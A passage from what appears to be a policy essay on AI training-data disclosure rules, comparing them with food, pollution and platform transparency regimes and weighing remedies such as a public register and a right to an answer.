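Outsiders could examine all four datasets directly. Three of the cases led to removals, each over a problem so extreme that hardly anyone would defend keeping the material. A filter that removes too many patients' stories would be less likely to cause a scandal, partly because nobody can see the missing pages. Developers also have an incentive not to disclose their data, since one that publishes everything may attract criticism that a more secretive rival avoids. The Washington Post studied C4, for example,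 while OpenAI kept the data behind ChatGPT secret.

### No such case yet from a mandated statement

No statement required by the EU or California appears to have led a developer to change its training data in 2025 or 2026. The closest example is a set of requests that the EU's AI Office sent in August 2026, but the office sent them because statements were missing, not because of anything a reader found in one.

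Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". That label normally means a voluntary request, so the requests' legal force is less certain than Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* suggests.

The lack of a case in which a mandated statement led to public scrutiny is only weak evidence that these statements don't work, because enforcement in the EU is only a few months old, whereas LAION-5B had been public for almost two years before Thiel's study. But the statements also give outsiders much less to examine than LAION-5B did. A researcher who reads that a developer "filters illegal content" can't search the dataset's entries or question its labels.

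### What disclosure has achieved elsewhere

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies on subjects such as company accounts, restaurant hygiene and toxic pollution. They argue that disclosure works when people use the information in a decision they already have to make and companies notice the resulting change in behaviour. For example, a diner can see a hygiene grade on a restaurant's door and walk away. Shen and colleagues conclude from the same comparison that disclosures are often ineffective or even counterproductive because the information is poor and companies find loopholes. The patient doesn't choose a chatbot by its filters, and she may not even know which model is behind the one she uses.

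In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure works only if legislators, companies and readers all do difficult jobs well, which rarely happens. Most people don't want to study a complicated subject before every decision, and each new notice competes with the others for their attention. This critique applies mainly to disclosures meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar choices, such as taking out a loan. It applies less to a statement that only a few specialists need to read, provided those specialists exist and can act on what they find.

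Food labels are also an example of disclosure with little enforcement. Random sampling in 1994 found widespread errors in vitamin figures, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels this way. Shen and colleagues report that the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. These agencies employ many food scientists, whereas few government agencies have AI experts.

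Companies can sue competitors over misleading labels, but such lawsuits are an unreliable substitute. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2014, but POM lost before a jury in 2016, although Shen and colleagues describe the lawsuit as successful. The Federal Trade Commission was meanwhile investigating POM's own health claims.

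Disclosure rules can also harm the people they are meant to help. Since 2023, American food companies have had to declare sesame as an allergen. Some could not easily keep traces of it out of their factories, so they deliberately added a little to their products and put it on the label. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer foods to choose from.

An AI developer could react to disclosure laws in a similar way. California requires it to state whether its training data includes copyrighted material or personal information. "Yes" is the safe answer, because a penalty for reporting too much is unlikely. If every developer answers "yes" without checking, readers can't tell which companies are careful.

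There is also good evidence that labels can change products. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies and found that labelling reduced the calories people consumed by about 7% and the trans fat in companies' products by about 64%. The trans fat figure rests on only a few studies, but it suggests that a label can influence a manufacturer more than its customers. Everyone measured trans fat in the same way, as a single number, and companies had other fats to use instead. Similarly, if AI developers agreed on a test set, they could all measure the removal rate for health pages in the same way, and they could often replace a word list with a classifier that takes context into account.

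Pollution disclosure is another frequently cited success. American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. The factories supplied the figures themselves, and other environmental rules became stricter over the same period, so disclosure probably explains only part of the decline.

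Even the restaurant grades are disputed. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that they reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data, and the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness later fell in neighbouring counties too, although they had not changed their grading. (Ho is also one of Shen's co-authors.)

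The most relevant success for AI comes from social media. Rankings by civil society groups prompted Apple and WordPress to publicise their good scores, and Twitter changed its reports to follow an outside toolkit. The companies changed their reporting, but not necessarily their conduct. These changes also depended on the companies' goodwill, and Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting after 2021.

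The EU then made reports compulsory for large platforms. In the first round, X, formerly Twitter, disclosed that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but at most two each for languages such as Dutch, Italian and Polish. Its next report showed a cut of almost 20% in its moderation team, and the European Commission cited that figure in a formal request for information in May 2024. The request didn't guarantee that X would hire anyone, but the compulsory figure gave the regulator something specific to ask about. Regulators could use a removal rate for each dialect in the same way.

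### Transparency theatre or a useful record

Critics use the term "transparency theatre" for disclosure that makes a company look accountable while it carries on as before. Shen and colleagues cite a related warning by the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute that "transparency-washing" can give the illusion of substantive change. Many statements about training data are open to this criticism because, as Orr argues, they list sources but leave out reasons.

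Defenders reply that an imperfect statement still creates a record that regulators, courts and researchers can use. Blankvoort and colleagues accept that the EU template has significant shortcomings, but call the disclosure duty "our best chance" for now to learn what goes into the leading models. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), explains that copyright holders need this information to negotiate a licence and to prove that a developer used their work, which they must do before they can prove that the use was illegal. She counts more than forty pending lawsuits against AI companies. The law firm writing in Mondaq's *AI Legal Updates* expects California's disclosures to significantly affect such cases. Developers must also update their statements whenever they substantially modify a system, so outsiders who keep old versions can see what changed.

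Whitmer and Rashkovich defend disclosure with historical examples. American food and drug companies fought labelling and safety laws that people now take for granted, and Congress often acted only after deaths or injuries. But these laws required more than disclosure. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in Europe in the 1960s, Congress required companies to disclose side effects and to prove that their drugs were safe and effective before selling them. This history supports binding rules on AI at least as much as it supports publishing summaries.

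A reader can tell whether a statement is useful or just for show by asking whether any discovery could prove it wrong. A court or an auditor could use "We did not train on user data" against a developer if it proved false, whereas almost no leak or audit could disprove "We use a variety of techniques to improve performance." By this test, some of what developers now disclose about their sources is useful, but most of what they say about filters is little more than show. Legislators could improve these statements by requiring a few checkable figures, without demanding trade secrets.

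### Comparing four remedies

| Remedy | Steps it would help with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A common register | Finding and comparing statements | It can store empty statements as easily as good ones |
| Funded intermediaries | Reading, understanding and comparing them | Funders can withdraw or apply pressure |
| A right to an answer | Objecting | An answer need not lead to a change |
| Public participation before selection | Objecting while change is still cheap | The developer may consult people and ignore them |

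A register is the cheapest of the four. The AI Office already has a common template, so it could ask providers to upload each summary to one public website and keep the old versions. AI Accountability Lab's tracker already does part of this, but the lab cannot compel companies to file anything. California's register of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, is a more ambitious model. Brokers pay an annual fee, and Shen and colleagues note that the register hosts a tool for requesting that data be deleted. A training data register could similarly have a button for sending the developer a question about a filter.

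Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can turn it into something the public can use. Such intermediaries did most of the work in the four dataset cases. But their funding can be precarious. The Stanford Internet Observatory, for example, shrank sharply in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations over its research on election misinformation. A levy on large developers, paid into a fund that neither the developers nor the government controls, would be safer than grants from individual companies. Intermediaries also need access to data, because even a well-funded group can only paraphrase a vague summary.

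A right to an answer would require the developer to reply to a specific question, with reasons, by a deadline. European data protection law already gives individuals a similar right, under which a company normally has one month to answer a person who asks what personal data it holds about her. A patients' group would need a broader right, because its complaint concerns a whole category of pages. The developer would have to say whether the removal rate was correct, whether it had tried an alternative and when it would next review the filter.

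This need not be very expensive. A developer that received 1,000 questions a year and spent two hours on each would need about one full-time employee. Publishing the answers would spare it from repeating them, and requiring a minimum number of signatures would discourage people from flooding it with questions. Of the four remedies, this one would most help people who have already found a problem. It would work best if a regulator could penalise false or evasive replies.

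With the other remedies, restoring missing pages usually has to wait for the next training run. Involving people before the data is chosen addresses this problem, and BigScience, an international research project, shows that it is possible. For the multilingual model it released in 2022, volunteers chose and documented the sources of 62% of the text, and most of the rest came from a filtered web crawl. Fluent speakers also helped set the filter thresholds for their languages. But the volunteers were mostly researchers with an interest in AI. A commercial developer would have to recruit and pay people with less time to spare, such as members of a patients' group.

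Sloane and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies may benefit from people's unpaid work or consult them to look responsible. A developer that asks patients about its word list should therefore agree beforehand to publish all their recommendations and say which it rejected and why.
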